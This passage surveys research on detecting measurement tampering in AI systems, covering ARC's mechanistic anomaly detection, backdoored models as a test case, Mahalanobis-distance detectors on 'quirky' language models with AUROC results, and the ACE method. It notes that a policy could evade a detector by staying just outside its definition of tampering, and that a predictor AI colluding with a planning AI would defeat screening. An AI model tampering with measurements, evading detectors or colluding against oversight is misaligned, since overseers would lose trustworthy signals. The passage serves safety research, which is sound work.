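Commenters on the post about weak-to-strong generalization raise a third objection, to using a detector in training. They argue that if tampering was the best strategy before the detector was used, the best remaining strategy will probably have most of the same effects but fall just outside the detector's definition of tampering. The reply is that tampering may look clearly different from honest success inside the model, so a fixed detector could catch the variations too. No experiment on these datasets tested this, because the examples were fixed and no agent was trying to evade detection.

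A detector might also screen a dangerous plan before anyone carries it out, because none of Roger and colleagues' methods needs the actual measurements of the case it is judging. This requires a detector that rarely fails. It would add little safety if the AI that predicts the measurements cooperated with the AI that proposes the plan, because the detector would then miss the dangerous plans it was meant to catch.

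### Looking for the normal reason

Christiano proposed a more general approach in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge). Researchers would start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict that picture. When the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond in a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, they would treat the case as suspect.

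Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy between two frames of video. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here it stays the same because the thief took care to match the original. An accurate model of the world would have to represent the swap to predict the picture, so its calculation would differ from the normal one.

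More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output for an input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond on camera. Let E[f] be its average over the normal cases. For a new input x*, the method has to determine how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary in the normal cases, and how much comes from something new. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A strange new vault may still contain a diamond that appears on camera for the normal reason, while a vault that looks entirely ordinary may not.

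The main obstacle was that ARC had no satisfactory definition of "explanation". Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove from a neural network's weights that diamonds tend to stay where they are. ARC was therefore trying to formalise a weaker kind of argument that new considerations could overturn. It also had to find such explanations inside large models, and Christiano saw a good chance that this would be impossible. Roger and colleagues also worry that a model might handle complicated cases with entirely different calculations from simple ones, so a real diamond could appear for a reason that looks new.

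ARC recommended backdoors as a first test. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and then does whatever an attacker trained it to do. Researchers give the detector normal inputs in advance, and it must flag when the trigger is causing the model's behaviour. They can easily check whether it succeeds because they built both the normal mechanism and the backdoor themselves. But ARC describes this as much more artificial than telling whether a camera shows a real diamond or has been hacked, so success on backdoors would be only indirect evidence that a detector can catch tampering.

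### Detecting when a model changes its method

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried simpler, statistical versions of the idea. They trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob.

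The detectors learned only from easy questions with names like Alice. They then had to recognise when the model was using the faulty rule on hard questions with new names. The new names mattered because earlier versions of the test used only Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well just by recognising "Alice". With more names, detection became harder on most tasks.

One typical detector measures how far the model's internal activity, z, is from its average on the trusted questions, μ. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, D:

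D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the activity normally varies in each direction. A change counts for more in a direction where the activity normally varies little.

The table gives the AUROC for telling the two kinds of answer apart, averaged over the detectors and for the best one:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
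| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. Detection was easy on arithmetic, but on city populations the detectors did very well with Mistral and little better than chance with Llama. The best scores overstate how well detection would work in practice, because nobody would know in advance which detector to use. Some of the differences may come from flaws in the data. For example, in the population task, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions with names like Alice and for none of the hard ones.

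Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test questions did better on average. The best of them scored 0.94 with Mistral and 0.79 with Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors that saw only trusted questions. This supports Roger and colleagues' decision to let detectors learn from the untrusted set.

They had also suggested combining several detectors, but the results for this are less encouraging. Methods that read the model's internal activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Methods that estimate how each part of the model affects its answer were more independent (a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison), but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

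The researchers trained these models to be unreliable, and nobody tampered with a measurement. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance could fall to chance on realistic tasks, and they call for tests closer to the intended use.

### Learning both explanations

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the tampering datasets for a later method, ACE. The concepts "the diamond is there" and "the checks all pass" fit the trusted data equally well, so ACE tries to learn both, so that someone can choose between them afterwards.

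ACE trains two classifiers together, and both must give the right answers on the trusted data. On the untrusted data, ACE repeatedly selects the examples where the classifiers are most likely to disagree and trains them to disagree there more confidently. For instance, if the first classifier gives a 70% chance of "yes" and the second a 60% chance of "no", the probability of this disagreement is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. ACE does not train the classifiers to disagree on the remaining examples, where the two concepts may well agree.

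The designers have to assume a minimum rate of disagreement. In tests on six image and language datasets, ACE did poorly when the true rate was below the assumed one, because it was then forced to produce false disagreements. Only 10% of the untrusted examples in the vault training data are fake positives, so an assumed rate of 50% would be too high.

Daniels and colleagues report that ACE was competitive with existing methods on the tampering benchmark, even though it did not use the untrusted measurements. That makes it promising when measurements rarely disagree and botched tampering provides few examples. But someone still has to work out which classifier has learned about the diamond. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few true labels from the new cases, but these may be impossible to get when people don't understand those cases. Overseers could instead reject the classifier that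 agrees more with the untrusted measurements, since the measurements are wrong in every fake positive.
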